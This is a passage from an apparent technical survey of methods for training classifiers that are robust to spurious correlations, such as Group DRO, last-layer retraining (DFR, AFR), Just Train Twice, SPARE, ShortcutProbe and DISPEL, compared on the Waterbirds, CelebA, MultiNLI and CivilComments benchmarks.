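MultiNLI was the only dataset on which the three methods that use group labels differed by more than chance would explain. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the spurious correlation there is too mild to justify balancing. Only 7% of the sentence pairs contain a negation word, so a network needs other features to classify most of the data, and the harm from discarding 96% of the pairs outweighs the benefit of removing the shortcut.

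Standard training scores surprisingly well in this table. It reaches 85.5% on Waterbirds, compared with 60.0% in Sagawa and colleagues' run with default settings, probably because many settings were searched using group-labelled validation data. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average validation accuracy instead, mean worst-group accuracy over the four datasets fell by 10.4 points for subsampling, 14.9 for Group DRO, 15.6 for standard training and 17.2 for reweighting. Subsampling beat standard training by only 5.3 points on the same measure. They conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it. Subsampling and reweighting still need group labels for both.

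Sagawa and colleagues had found a larger gap between Group DRO and reweighting: 91.4% against 88.0% on Waterbirds, 88.9% against 83.3% on CelebA, and 77.7% against 64.8% on MultiNLI. They also tuned the correction for group size, which Idrissi and colleagues do not list among their tuned settings, and this may explain part of the difference between the two papers' results.

In theory, too, fixed weights cannot always replace Group DRO. Suppose training can end in one of three networks, whose losses on two groups are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). Group DRO selects the third, because its worst loss is 0.6 rather than 1. Any fixed pair of weights adding up to one gives the third network a weighted loss of 0.6 and the better of the other two at most 0.5, so minimizing the weighted loss never selects the third. Sagawa and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist when the loss is convex, but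 the loss of a neural network is not convex.

Reweighting has the same dependence on regularisation as Group DRO, and subsampling mostly avoids it. The reason is clearest for a linear classifier that can separate the training data. Without regularisation, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges in direction to the maximum-margin solution:

$$\min_{w}\;\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,w^{\top}x_i\ge 1\;\text{ for every training example } i$$

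The weights of the examples do not appear in this problem, so changing them does not affect the solution in the long run. Removing an example can affect it, because that removes a constraint. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data to balance the groups lowers the worst-group error of maximum-margin classifiers when the features have heavy tails (extreme values are fairly common). A large group is more likely to contain extreme examples, and a maximum-margin boundary depends on the few examples closest to it.

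Large networks behave similarly. When Idrissi and colleagues trained with only weak regularisation and no early stopping, mean worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for reweighting and 10.3 for Group DRO, but by 1.5 for subsampling. Subsampling was also about seven times faster than either of the other methods. They recommend trying subsampling first, which is sensible when the shortcut dominates the data, as in Waterbirds. When the correlation is weaker, as in MultiNLI, Group DRO is worth the extra tuning.

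### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum of the features produced by the rest of the network. If a network relies on the background only because this layer gives the background features too much weight, retraining the layer should be enough to fix the problem. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) developed deep feature reweighting (DFR) from this idea in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*.

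They trained ResNet-50 networks on versions of Waterbirds. They first tested whether the networks had learned to recognise the birds at all, using test images of birds on a plain grey background.

| Training birds on their usual background | Worst-group accuracy, normal test images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

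The network trained without any minority images recognised birds on grey backgrounds about as well as the one trained on balanced data. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for a whole image is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. For example, if a waterbird scores +2 and the forest behind it scores −3, the total is −1 and the network predicts "landbird". Halving the influence of the background changes the total to +0.5 and corrects the prediction.

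DFR has two stages. It trains a network on all the training data in the standard way, with no group labels. Then it discards the last layer, freezes everything else, and fits a new last layer on a group-balanced set 𝒟̂ of held-out images:

$$\min_{w,b}\;\frac{1}{|\hat{\mathcal{D}}|}\sum_{i\in\hat{\mathcal{D}}}\log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i(w^{\top}\phi(x_i)+b)}\big)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

The vector φ(x) contains the 2,048 features that the frozen network computes, and the label y is +1 or −1. The background does not predict the class in the balanced set, so using it would do little to reduce the new layer's training loss. The ℓ1 penalty, λ‖w‖₁, sets many weights to exactly zero. The penalty matters because there are about four times as many features as images. Without it, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds falls from 92.9% to 87.7%.

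DFR needs group labels only on the held-out data, and uses them both for retraining and for choosing λ. On Waterbirds, it used about 500 labelled images and reached 92.9%, compared with the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues report for Group DRO. It scored 88.3% on CelebA, 74.7% on MultiNLI and 70.1% on CivilComments, compared with published Group DRO figures of 88.9%, 77.7% and 69.9%. The Waterbirds comparison favours DFR somewhat, because the validation set contains more minority images than the training set. Later methods retrain the last layer without a group-balanced set, but they have to guess which examples belong to the minority groups.

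Kirichenko and colleagues also tried taking the balanced set from the training data.

| Balanced set for the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation data | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Training data that the network has already seen | 90.2% | 80.7% | 71.5% | 58.0% |
| Training data, with the minority groups kept out of the first stage | 89.9% | 89.0% | 73.0% | 66.5% |

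A network computes different features for a minority image it has trained on than for a new image of the same kind, so a last layer fitted to the images already used in training works less well on new ones. Leaving minority images out when training the earlier layers avoids this. Someone with only a few labelled minority examples should therefore consider saving them for the last layer, even though the earlier layers then can't learn from them.

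A group can therefore be missing from the training data as long as it has examples in the held-out data. If it is missing from both, the balanced set is empty, as with subsampling.

### How many labelled examples each group needs

Neither Idrissi and colleagues nor Kirichenko and colleagues varied the number of labelled Waterbirds images per group while holding everything else fixed, but the variants they tested allow a rough comparison. In the table, ImageNet is the large general image collection used to train the starting weights.

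| Images per group | Source | What training changes | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | Training set | Whole network, starting from ImageNet weights | 89.1% |
| 56 | Training set | Last layer, after a first stage without minority images | 89.9% |
| About 130 | Validation set | Last layer, after a first stage on all training images | 92.9% |
| About 130 | Validation set | Whole network, starting from ImageNet weights | 89.3% |
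| About 130 | Validation set | Whole network, starting from random weights | 35.6% |

With more than twice as many images per group, training only the last layer scored 3 points higher and training the whole network scored almost the same. The whole-network comparison takes its first figure from Idrissi and colleagues and its second from Kirichenko and colleagues, who tuned differently. The starting weights made a far larger difference. Waterbirds needs few labelled images because a network trained on ImageNet can already tell many birds apart.

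In Ahsan and colleagues' 2026 tests, DFR with 25 images per group helped on Waterbirds but lowered worst-group accuracy on skin lesions, so we can't use the number of images that is enough on Waterbirds to predict how many a medical dataset needs.

Kirichenko and colleagues varied the amount of retraining data on ImageNet-9, a set of 45,000 training images in nine broad classes. They retrained the classifier's last layer on random subsets of different sizes, drawn from images that show objects on randomly chosen backgrounds. Retraining improved accuracy on objects with unfamiliar backgrounds, but the background still influenced some predictions. On test images with mismatched backgrounds, the original classifier predicted the background's class 14.8% of the time, and the retrained one did so 11.2% of the time.

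Averaging over several balanced sets gives some of the benefit of more data without more minority labels. The smallest group limits the size of a balanced set, but each random draw from the larger groups gives a different set. Kirichenko and colleagues fit the last layer on ten such sets and average the weights. On CelebA, averaging three fits instead of using one raised worst-group accuracy from 85% to 88.6%.

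### When the network has not learned the core feature

A new last layer can only use features that the network already computes. Le and colleagues examined this limit on the ISIC skin lesion dataset. Their balanced set had 60 images per group, including the 60 malignant lesions with pasted patches.

| | Standard training | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign without patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign with patch | 100% | 95.8% |
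| Malignant without patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant with pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but both figures are for the group that was worst under standard training. After retraining, the lowest accuracy is 77.7%, on benign lesions without a patch, so by the usual definition the improvement is 13 points, not 21.

The patch also still affects the predictions. A classifier that ignored patches would be about equally accurate with and without them, but DFR did 13 points better on malignant lesions with a patch and 18 points better on benign ones. The pasting may contribute to this, because every patched malignant lesion in the balanced and test sets has a pasted patch and every patched benign lesion has a real one. A classifier that can tell pasted patches from real ones could use the difference as a new shortcut.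 Le and colleagues did not test whether this happened.

They looked instead at which parts of the image activate individual features. Some features responded to the lesion and others to the patch, and DFR gave weights of zero to many of the latter. A third kind responded to the lesion when there was no patch and switched to the patch when there was one. A simple model of such a feature is

$$z=(1-s)\,c+s\,p$$

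where s is 1 if there is a patch and 0 otherwise, c describes the lesion and p the patch. With a patch present, z contains no information about the lesion, and no weight in the last layer can bring it back. DFR kept some of these features. Le and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the remaining reliance on patches: the retraining may have failed to select the features that describe only the lesion, or standard training may not have learned the lesion well enough. Their experiment does not decide between these, and they caution that activation maps may be inaccurate.

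Kirichenko and colleagues had already published evidence that bears on the second explanation, some of which conflicts with their paper's title. On Waterbirds, DFR reached only 53.9% without ImageNet weights, but 88.7% with ImageNet weights and only the last layer trained on Waterbirds. Most of the bird features the network uses therefore come from ImageNet, so Waterbirds provides little evidence about whether training on data with a shortcut teaches the core feature. CelebA provides better evidence. DFR reached 85.0% there without ImageNet weights, on a training set 34 times as large.

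They also trained small networks from scratch on coloured digits in five classes, where each class had its own usual colour, and fitted the last layer on digits with random colours.

| Training digits in the usual colour of their class | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99.5% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, worst-group accuracy | 85.1% | 66.0% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DFR, worst-group accuracy | 93.8% | 92.6% | 91.6% | 80.4% | 77.3% |

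Standard training on digits with no correlation between colour and shape gave 94.5% accuracy. At 95% correlation, the network had learned the shapes almost as well, although its own predictions mostly followed colour. At 100% correlation, it had learned the shapes less well, but far better than one would expect from its score of zero.

A harder test placed a handwritten 0 or 1, the spurious feature, above a photograph of a car or truck, the core feature. When the digit agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, the retrained last layer came close to the best achievable accuracy. When the digit always agreed, retraining worked about as well as it did on a network trained on the digits alone, where it gave 61.4% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The objection holds in this last case, because the network had learned almost nothing about cars and trucks that a last layer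 could use.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about which experiment a given dataset resembles. Last-layer retraining works when pretraining supplies the core feature, or when the training data contain enough minority examples or a core feature simple enough to learn alongside the shortcut. Alavi's 2026 experiment with four shortcuts met none of these conditions well, and DFR fell far short there. Group DRO did even worse, so retraining the whole network with full group labels is not a reliable remedy either. Kirichenko and colleagues summarise a 2022 follow-up by Izmailov and colleagues, which found that features from standard training are about as good as those from Group DRO on several datasets.

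## Training with few group labels or none

Group DRO needs a group label on every training example, and deep feature reweighting (DFR) needs one on each of a few hundred held-out examples. Several methods need fewer labels. They infer which examples belong to the minority groups, either from a small labelled set or from the behaviour of a network trained in the standard way, and then give those examples more weight. This reduces annotation, but the data must still contain minority examples.

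### A few labels that label the rest

Fewer group labels are needed if one network is trained to recognise the spurious feature and its predictions are used to label the data for a second network. *Spread Spurious Attribute* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022) starts from a small set of images with group labels and a large training set with only class labels. The method has four steps.

1. Split both sets into parts. Train a network on one part of each to predict the spurious feature, such as the background, and check it on the rest of the labelled set.
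2. Use this network to predict the feature on the training images it has not seen.
3. Repeat with the parts exchanged until every training image has a predicted value, and combine that value with the known class to get a predicted group label.
4. Run Group DRO with the predicted group labels, and choose its settings on the set with true labels.

In the first step, the network learns from the unlabelled images by treating its own confident predictions as correct:

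$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{labelled}}\big[\mathrm{CE}(\hat p(\cdot\mid x),s)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{unlabelled}}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\max_{s'}\hat p(s'\mid x)\ge\tau_g\}\;\mathrm{CE}(\hat p(\cdot\mid x),\hat s(x))\big]$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss, s the annotated value of the feature, ŝ(x) the value to which the network assigns the highest probability, and τ_g a confidence threshold. With a single threshold for all groups, most of the images that pass come from the majority. In a CelebA run with 993 labelled images, about 105,000 unlabelled portraits passed a fixed threshold, but only 712 of them were of blond men. Nam and colleagues fix the threshold for the smallest group and raise the others until every group contributes about the same number of images. In the same run, each group then contributed between 501 and 716 images, and the share of blond men the network classified as men rose from 67.8%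 to 75.7%.

The predicted groups contain many misclassified people. In that run, the network also misclassified 7.3% of the blond women as men. If these rates hold across the training set, the predicted group "blond men" has about 1,050 men and 1,670 women. Men still make up 39% of this group, compared with 6% of all blond people in the data, and this was enough for a worst-group accuracy of 86.7%.

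The next table shows worst-group accuracy for different numbers of group labels. It also includes Just Train Twice, which uses the same labels only to choose its settings.

| Share of the validation set with group labels | 100% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, labelled images | 1,199 | 240 | 120 | 60 |
| Spread Spurious Attribute | 89.0% | 88.9% | 88.9% | 87.1% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 84.0% | 86.9% | 76.0% |
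| CelebA, labelled images | 19,867 | 3,973 | 1,987 | 993 |
| Spread Spurious Attribute | 89.8% | 88.9% | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 81.1% | 81.1% | 81.1% | 82.2% |

A tenth of the validation labels was enough to match group DRO with true group labels on all the training data, which reached 89.2% on Waterbirds and 88.5% on CelebA in Nam and colleagues' runs. On Waterbirds, that tenth gave the background predictor 58 images to learn from, 6 of them from the worst group. So few images were enough, probably because forest and water are easy to tell apart. A feature that only an expert can recognize, such as a laboratory's staining pattern, may require more images.

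The method uses more minority examples than the 6 labelled images, because Group DRO trains on the 56 waterbirds on land in the training set. Without those 56, every image predicted to be a waterbird on land would be a mistake, and Group DRO would give extra weight to waterbirds on water that the predictor had misclassified.

### The mistakes of a first network

Just Train Twice trains its first network for T passes, collects the training images that this network misclassifies into an error set E, and counts each of them λ times when it trains the second:

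$$\lambda\sum_{i\in E}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)+\sum_{i\notin E}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

On Waterbirds, the best settings were T = 60 and λ = 100. Liu and colleagues used the group annotations afterwards to see which images were in the error set. Their published rates give the following counts, rounded to whole images.

| Group | Training images | In the error set | Weighted count in the second training | Share before | Share after |
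|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 4,907 | 1.2% | 16.2% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 68 | 6,916 | 3.8% | 22.9% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 136 | 14,521 | 22.0% | 48.0% |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 | 3,894 | 73.0% | 12.9% |
| Total | 4,795 | 257 | 30,238 | 100% | 100% |

The first network is a mediocre detector of minority examples. It finds 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land but only 68 of the 184 landbirds on water, and 140 of the 257 images in the error set belong to the majority groups. Even so, the weighting changes the mix enough to lower the background rule's accuracy from 95% to 61%, below the 64% from always predicting "waterbird".

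The 136 waterbirds on water look like noise, but they help. Waterbirds are the rarer class, and the first network makes more mistakes on them for that reason. When Liu and colleagues took these images out of the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. The table suggests why. Without their extra weight, landbirds would make up 87% of the weighted images with a water background, so water would become evidence for a landbird and the shortcut would return with its sign reversed. (A factor of 100 may also be too high for the smaller error set.)

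Exchanging each image in the error set for a random image from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points, so the choice of images within a group matters little. The number of passes used to train the first network matters more. After too few, the network misclassifies images of every kind, and after too many, it has memorised the minority images and the error set shrinks. The error set also has to stay fixed. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% when the set was updated every 50 passes from the second network's own mistakes, but 77.1% when it was updated every 10. Liu and colleagues still use group labels on the validation data to choose T, λ and the other settings.

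The error set is less informative on text. In MultiNLI, the worst group is neutral sentence pairs with a negation word, which make up 1.0% of the training data and 2.2% of the error set. In CivilComments, toxic comments that mention an identity are about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, while non-toxic comments that mention one are at most 0.09 times as common. The method therefore mostly gives more weight to the toxic class on CivilComments. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the two classes also matches Group DRO on this dataset.

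Suppose now that the 240 minority images are missing, as in Waterbirds-100%. The first network still makes some mistakes, but all of them are on birds in front of their usual background. For any weights w_i that the method gives to the training images, the weighted accuracy of the background rule is

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{1}[\text{background of } x_i \text{ agrees with } y_i]}{\sum_i w_i}=1$$

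because the indicator is 1 for every image. No choice of weights can make the background less predictive. The argument covers every method that selects, repeats or reweights existing examples, which includes most of the methods that follow.

### Early outputs and clusters

Just Train Twice relies on an observation, that networks fit the majority groups first. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, derive it for a network with two layers. They treat each input as the sum of a core feature, a spurious feature v_s and noise. Early in training, the contribution of v_s to the output for class c grows in proportion to

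$$\lVert v_s\rVert^2\;\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n}$$

where n_{c,s} is the number of examples of class c with the feature, n_{c',s} the number in the other class, and n the total. For the land background in Waterbirds the fraction is (3,498 − 56)/4,795 = 0.72, and for the water background it is (1,057 − 184)/4,795 = 0.18. The output for a waterbird on water therefore moves towards "waterbird", while the output for a waterbird on land moves the other way. Within one class, the two groups drift apart, provided the majority is larger than the minority by more than the noise can hide.

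Their method, SPARE, clusters the examples of each class by the network's output after one or two passes. In the second training, it draws more often from small clusters and less often from large ones. An older method, GEORGE, clusters examples by the network's internal features at the end of training. In Yang and colleagues' tests, GEORGE reached 76.2% on Waterbirds and 54.9% on CelebA, compared with 91.6% and 90.3% for SPARE. By the end of training, a large network has fitted the minority examples too, which probably makes the groups harder to separate.

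SPARE needs little tuning, but on the benchmarks Yang and colleagues still used group labels to choose the training pass at which to cluster, comparing the clusters with the groups in the validation set. On Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs in nine broad classes with no known shortcut, they chose the pass without group labels. They inspected the clusters from a few early passes by eye and saw that one cluster of insects consisted of pictures with green leaves. The network had been classifying frogs on leaves as insects. After resampling, accuracy rose from 80.8% to 92.3% on the minority group of frogs and from 91.7% to 92.9% on the minority group of insects. Just Train Twice, tuned with group labels created for this experiment, did as well on the minority group of frogs but had an accuracy of only 75.0% on the minority group of insects.

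If all the waterbirds in a dataset are on water, clustering still divides them. The clusters might then reflect the birds' size or the lighting, and resampling would balance those features instead of the background.

### Weighting held-out examples for the last layer

DFR fits a new last layer on a group-balanced set. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), from Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, aims for the same balance without group labels. It trains a network in the standard way on 80% of the training data and retrains the last layer on the other 20%, where example i gets the weight

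$$\mu_i\;\propto\;\frac{1}{n_{y_i}}\,e^{-\gamma\,\hat p_i}$$

Here p̂_i is the probability the first network gave the correct class, n_{y_i} is the number of examples in that class, and γ controls how much the weights differ. With γ = 4.4, an image whose correct class got a probability of 0.05 counts about 52 times as much as an image of the same class that got 0.95. A penalty keeps the new layer close to the old one. The images must be ones the first network wasn't trained on, because once a network has fitted its training images, it gives the correct class a high probability on nearly all of them.

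On Waterbirds, this weighting gave the four groups 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight, not far from a quarter each. Those shares come from a random fifth of the training set, which has only about 11 waterbirds on land and 37 landbirds on water, but AFR still reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.4%. As with DFR, the first network already supplies good bird features.

On CelebA the weights stay unbalanced. A standard network does worst on blond men and second worst on blond women, who outnumber the men by about 16 to 1, so a weighting strong enough to raise the men's share raises the women's share much more. To check whether a better formula would help, Qiu and colleagues trained a neural network to find the most balanced weights it could from the first network's predictions and the class labels, but it also failed to balance them. With truly balanced weights, last-layer retraining reached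 86%, compared with 82.0% for AFR. The missing labels therefore lower the result by about 4 points here, although the blond men are all in the data. SPARE avoids this limit by using information from early training, and Spread Spurious Attribute avoids it by using information from labels.

AFR uses group labels only to choose its settings. On Waterbirds, it achieved nearly its full improvement with 5 labelled images, while DFR, trained on the same 5, did worse than standard training. Five images are hardly enough to measure accuracy on four groups, but every value of the setting γ between 0 and 30 improved on standard training, so a poor choice did little harm. On CelebA, DFR overtook AFR when more labels were available. A handful of group labels is therefore more useful for choosing settings, but with a few dozen, it is worth training on them.

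*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* describes a simpler method, which retrains the last layer on class-balanced held-out data. This needs no group labels, even for tuning. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.6%, slightly above DFR's 92.4% in the same tests, but much of that is because balancing the classes in the Waterbirds validation set also balances the groups. The CelebA validation set is as skewed as its training set. Only 6% of its blond people are men, and after class balancing, nine in ten men are still non-blond. Worst-group accuracy there was 73.7%, compared with 87.0% for DFR. The three MultiNLI classes are already the same size, so balancing changes nothing, and worst-group accuracy was lower than with standard training.

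The same paper also tests splitting the training data at random, training the model on one part, and retraining its last layer on the other with balanced classes. This improved worst-group accuracy by up to 17 points over class-balanced training on all the data. The gain is surprising because both parts are as skewed as the whole, and the paper doesn't explain it.

To get closer to DFR's worst-group accuracy, the paper adds selective last-layer finetuning (SELF). SELF adjusts the last layer on held-out examples where the fully trained network disagrees with a copy saved early in training. These examples include more from minority groups than a random sample. SELF needs class labels only for the examples it selects, as few as 20, but it uses some group labels to choose its settings. The table compares the worst-group accuracies reported in each method's own paper.

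| Method | Source of the minority examples | Group labels for tuning | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread Spurious Attribute | Training set | Yes, also used in training | 89.0% | 89.8% | 76.6% |
| Just Train Twice | Training set | Yes | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% |
| SPARE | Training set | Yes | 91.6% | 90.3% | not tested |
| AFR | A fifth of the training set | Yes | 90.4% | 82.0% | 73.4% |
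| Last layer with balanced classes | Half the validation set | No | 92.6% | 73.7% | 64.7% |
| SELF | Half the validation set | Yes | 93.0% | 83.9% | 70.7% |
| Group DRO with all labels (Nam and colleagues) | Training set | Yes | 89.2% | 88.5% | 76.6% |

Differences of two or three points between papers mean little, because their training set-ups differ. The two methods with the highest scores on Waterbirds train on its balanced validation set. CelebA is a fairer test, and both methods score lower on it than SPARE and Spread Spurious Attribute.

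### No group labels at any stage

More recent work also tries to avoid using group labels for tuning. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, look for the shortcut among the features that a trained network computes, instead of guessing which examples are in the minority. They assume that images from different classes that get the same prediction probably share a feature that doesn't define the class. For example, an image of a landbird on a lake that the network classifies as a waterbird shares the lake background with images of real waterbirds.

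The method takes a set of held-out images, the probe set, and searches for a small subspace of the feature space. If v is the feature vector of an image and the K columns of a matrix A span the subspace, the part of v inside it is

$$P_A v=A(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}v$$

Zheng and colleagues adjust A until the last layer, given only P_A v, still predicts the class it predicted from the whole vector, both on images where that prediction is right and on images where it is wrong. An additional term keeps P_A v close to v. They then retrain the last layer to minimise

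$$\lambda\,\frac{\mathcal{L}(v)}{\mathcal{L}(P_A v)}$$

which is the loss on the full features divided by the loss on the projected ones. The new layer can lower this ratio by classifying well from the full features and badly from the subspace. All settings are chosen by the accuracy on the worst class, which needs no group labels. The next table gives worst-group accuracies from their comparison, in which none of the methods had group labels. CheXpert is a collection of chest X-rays with combinations of race and gender as the spurious feature.

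| | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 80.3% | 45.6% | 22.0% | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 40.6% | 60.4% | 71.6% | 68.3% |
| DFR with class labels in place of group labels | 90.3% | 72.2% | 72.7% | 72.6% | 76.6% |
| AFR | 88.7% | 77.8% | 72.4% | 66.6% | 74.6% |
| ShortcutProbe | 90.8% | 83.4% | 75.0% | 74.3% | 79.9% |

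ShortcutProbe does best on every dataset. It beats retraining the last layer with class labels by 11 points on CelebA, but by at most 3.3 points on the other datasets and only half a point on Waterbirds. The figures for Just Train Twice may not be comparable with the rest. The 86.7% on Waterbirds matches what Liu and colleagues got by tuning with group labels, while the 40.6% on CelebA matches what they got by tuning on average accuracy.

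Only part of the gain comes from learning the subspace. On CheXpert, retraining with a randomly chosen subspace also did better than retraining without a subspace, though a learned subspace did better still.

ShortcutProbe also depends on minority examples, though the argument about weights does not apply to it because it does not reweight examples. When Zheng and colleagues drew the probe set from the Waterbirds training data, the method barely improved on standard training, because the network already classified nearly all of those images correctly. The method needs new images on which the shortcut causes mistakes. If the held-out landbirds were all on land, the ones mistaken for waterbirds would not share a water background with the real waterbirds, and the search would find some other feature.

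ShortcutProbe's result on NICO, a set of animal photographs sorted by context, seems to contradict this. Each class appears at test time in a context that was missing from training, yet ShortcutProbe reached 90.5%, compared with 75.9% for standard training. But NICO's training images show each animal in several other contexts, so a network can learn that the setting varies while the animal stays the same. Waterbirds-100% has no comparable images.

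Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) use a method closer to AFR in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation without Group Annotation*. They retrain the last layer on k high-loss and k low-loss held-out examples from each class, taking those with the highest loss as minority examples and those with the lowest as majority examples. To choose k, they use EIIL to divide other held-out data into artificial environments, then pick the value with the highest accuracy on the worst environment. On their datasets with spurious correlations, the share of minority examples differed between a class's two environments by 28.7 points on average. This is far from a clean separation, but it can be enough to show which settings favour the majority.

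They also built a dataset with two independent shortcuts and withheld the labels for one. Methods that used the available labels less did better against both shortcuts together, because training against the labelled shortcut does not remove the other.

### How rare minority examples can become

Rarer minority examples are easier to find, because the network relies more on the shortcut and its mistakes are a clearer sign of which examples don't fit the shortcut. But there are also fewer of them to learn from.

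Yang and colleagues' coloured digits show that the first effect can persist even when few training examples go against the shortcut. The data have five classes, and 99.5% of the training digits in each class have that class's colour. If the training set has the usual 60,000 digits, about 300 break this pattern, or about 15 for each combination of class and unusual colour. Standard training and Learning from Failure scored 0% on the worst group. Just Train Twice reached 74.5%, GEORGE 76.4% and SPARE 83.0%, compared with 78.5% for Group DRO with every group label. So a lack of group labels need not lower worst-group accuracy, even when only 0.5% of the examples break the pattern. Digits are simple shapes, however, and 15 examples of a skin lesion would probably teach a network much less.

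A model that Ghaznavi and colleagues use allows a rough calculation of where the search fails. They assume that the network's scores for the correct class follow two normal distributions within each class, one for minority examples with mean μ_min and one for majority examples with mean μ_maj. Let ε be the minority's share of the class, and suppose for simplicity that both distributions have the same standard deviation σ. A minority example is then at least as common as a majority example at every score below

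$$\ell^{*}=\frac{\mu_{\min}+\mu_{\text{maj}}}{2}-\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu_{\text{maj}}-\mu_{\min}}\,\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

As ε shrinks, the logarithm grows and the cut-off moves down into the tail of the minority's distribution. The table gives the expected numbers for a class of 10,000 images in which the two means are 3σ apart.

| Minority share of the class | Minority images | Minority images below the cut-off |
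|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 349 |
| 1% | 100 | 49 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 2 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

From the first row to the third, the number of minority images falls by a factor of 50, and the number that a method could pick out by score falls by a factor of about 165. A larger gap between the means slows this decline. A method can also accept a less pure selection, as Just Train Twice does, but then it gives extra weight to majority images too.

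When a dataset has several shortcuts, its rarest groups are much smaller. In UrbanCars, the classes are city cars and country cars, and both the background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, correlate with the class. In Yang and colleagues' tests, SPARE reached a worst-group accuracy of 76.9% and Just Train Twice reached 55.8%. The error set of Just Train Twice missed many minority images, so the few it found needed a heavy weight, which strengthened whichever correlation remained among them. In Alavi's experiment with four shortcuts, Group DRO fell far short even with every group label, so better guesses about group membership would not have been enough.

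## Filling in a group that the data lack

Reweighting, resampling and last-layer retraining need at least a few minority examples. When a group is missing from all the data and nobody can collect it, the remaining option is to make examples of it. DISPEL does this by averaging examples that contain the spurious feature with examples of another class. SPIRE edits images to add or remove the feature. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) generates images that change the classifier's decision and asks a teacher which class they show.

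When a spurious feature always accompanies the core feature, labels alone can't identify which is the core one, so all three methods need outside knowledge. In each, somebody decides that a new example keeps its class even though the spurious feature has changed.

### Mixing in the missing feature

*Eliminating Spurious Correlations from Pre-trained Models via Data Mixing* (Xue, Payani and colleagues, 2023) presents DISPEL, a method for networks that have already learned a shortcut. DISPEL can mix inputs, but the paper's main experiments mix embeddings, the feature vectors that a network passes to its last layer. The method requires a large set of examples with class labels and a small set with the same number of examples from each group that contains the spurious feature. If the feature occurs in only one class, the small set contains only that class. DISPEL goes through the large set as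 follows.

1. Select each example x, with label y, for mixing with probability α.
2. For a selected example, pick a random example x′ of the same class from the small set. If the small set has none of that class, pick x′ from any class.
3. Replace x with a weighted average and keep the label y:

$$\tilde{x}=(1-s)\,x+s\,x',\qquad \tilde{y}=y$$

4. Retrain the last layer on the resulting set.

The exception in step 2 fills the empty group. Xue and colleagues tested it on CivilComments, where they removed every non-toxic comment that mentions Black people from the training data. A network trained on the rest correctly classified 97.2% of the toxic comments that mention Black people, but only about 17% of the non-toxic comments that do. They used toxic comments that mention Black people as the small set. DISPEL mixed these into non-toxic comments and kept the label "non-toxic".

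| | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 17.9% | 90.7% |
| Group DRO | 18.4% | 90.0% |
| DFR | 18.2% | 90.2% |
| Last layer retrained on the large set alone | 21.8% | 91.0% |
| Last layer retrained on the small set alone | 1.8% | 12.6% |
| DISPEL | 62.8% | 91.6% |

Group DRO and DFR had data from only the three remaining groups and barely improved on standard training. Fitting the last layer to the small set alone did worst, because that set contains only one class and the resulting model classifies nearly everything as toxic.

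In a simplified embedding with two numbers, the first could be 1 for toxic comments and −1 for non-toxic ones, and the second 1 if the comment mentions Black people and 0 otherwise. Mixing in a share s = 0.3 of a toxic comment with a mention, (1, 1), turns a non-toxic comment without one, (−1, 0), into (−0.4, 0.3), and a toxic comment without one, (1, 0), into (1, 0.3). Both results have the same second number, so it no longer helps to separate the classes, while the first still does. But the non-toxic comment has also taken on some toxic content. At s = 0.5 its first number would be 0, and above that it would look more toxic than not. So s has to be large enough to add the mention but small enough to preserve the class.

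Deleting every comment that contains the mention might seem simpler. Xue and colleagues prove that this does not help a linear model that has already learned the shortcut. Let w₂ be the weight on the spurious feature x₂. For the squared error on one example,

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_2}\big(w^{\top}x+b-y\big)^2=2\,\big(w^{\top}x+b-y\big)\,x_2$$

This is zero whenever x₂ is zero, so training on examples without the feature leaves w₂ exactly where it was.

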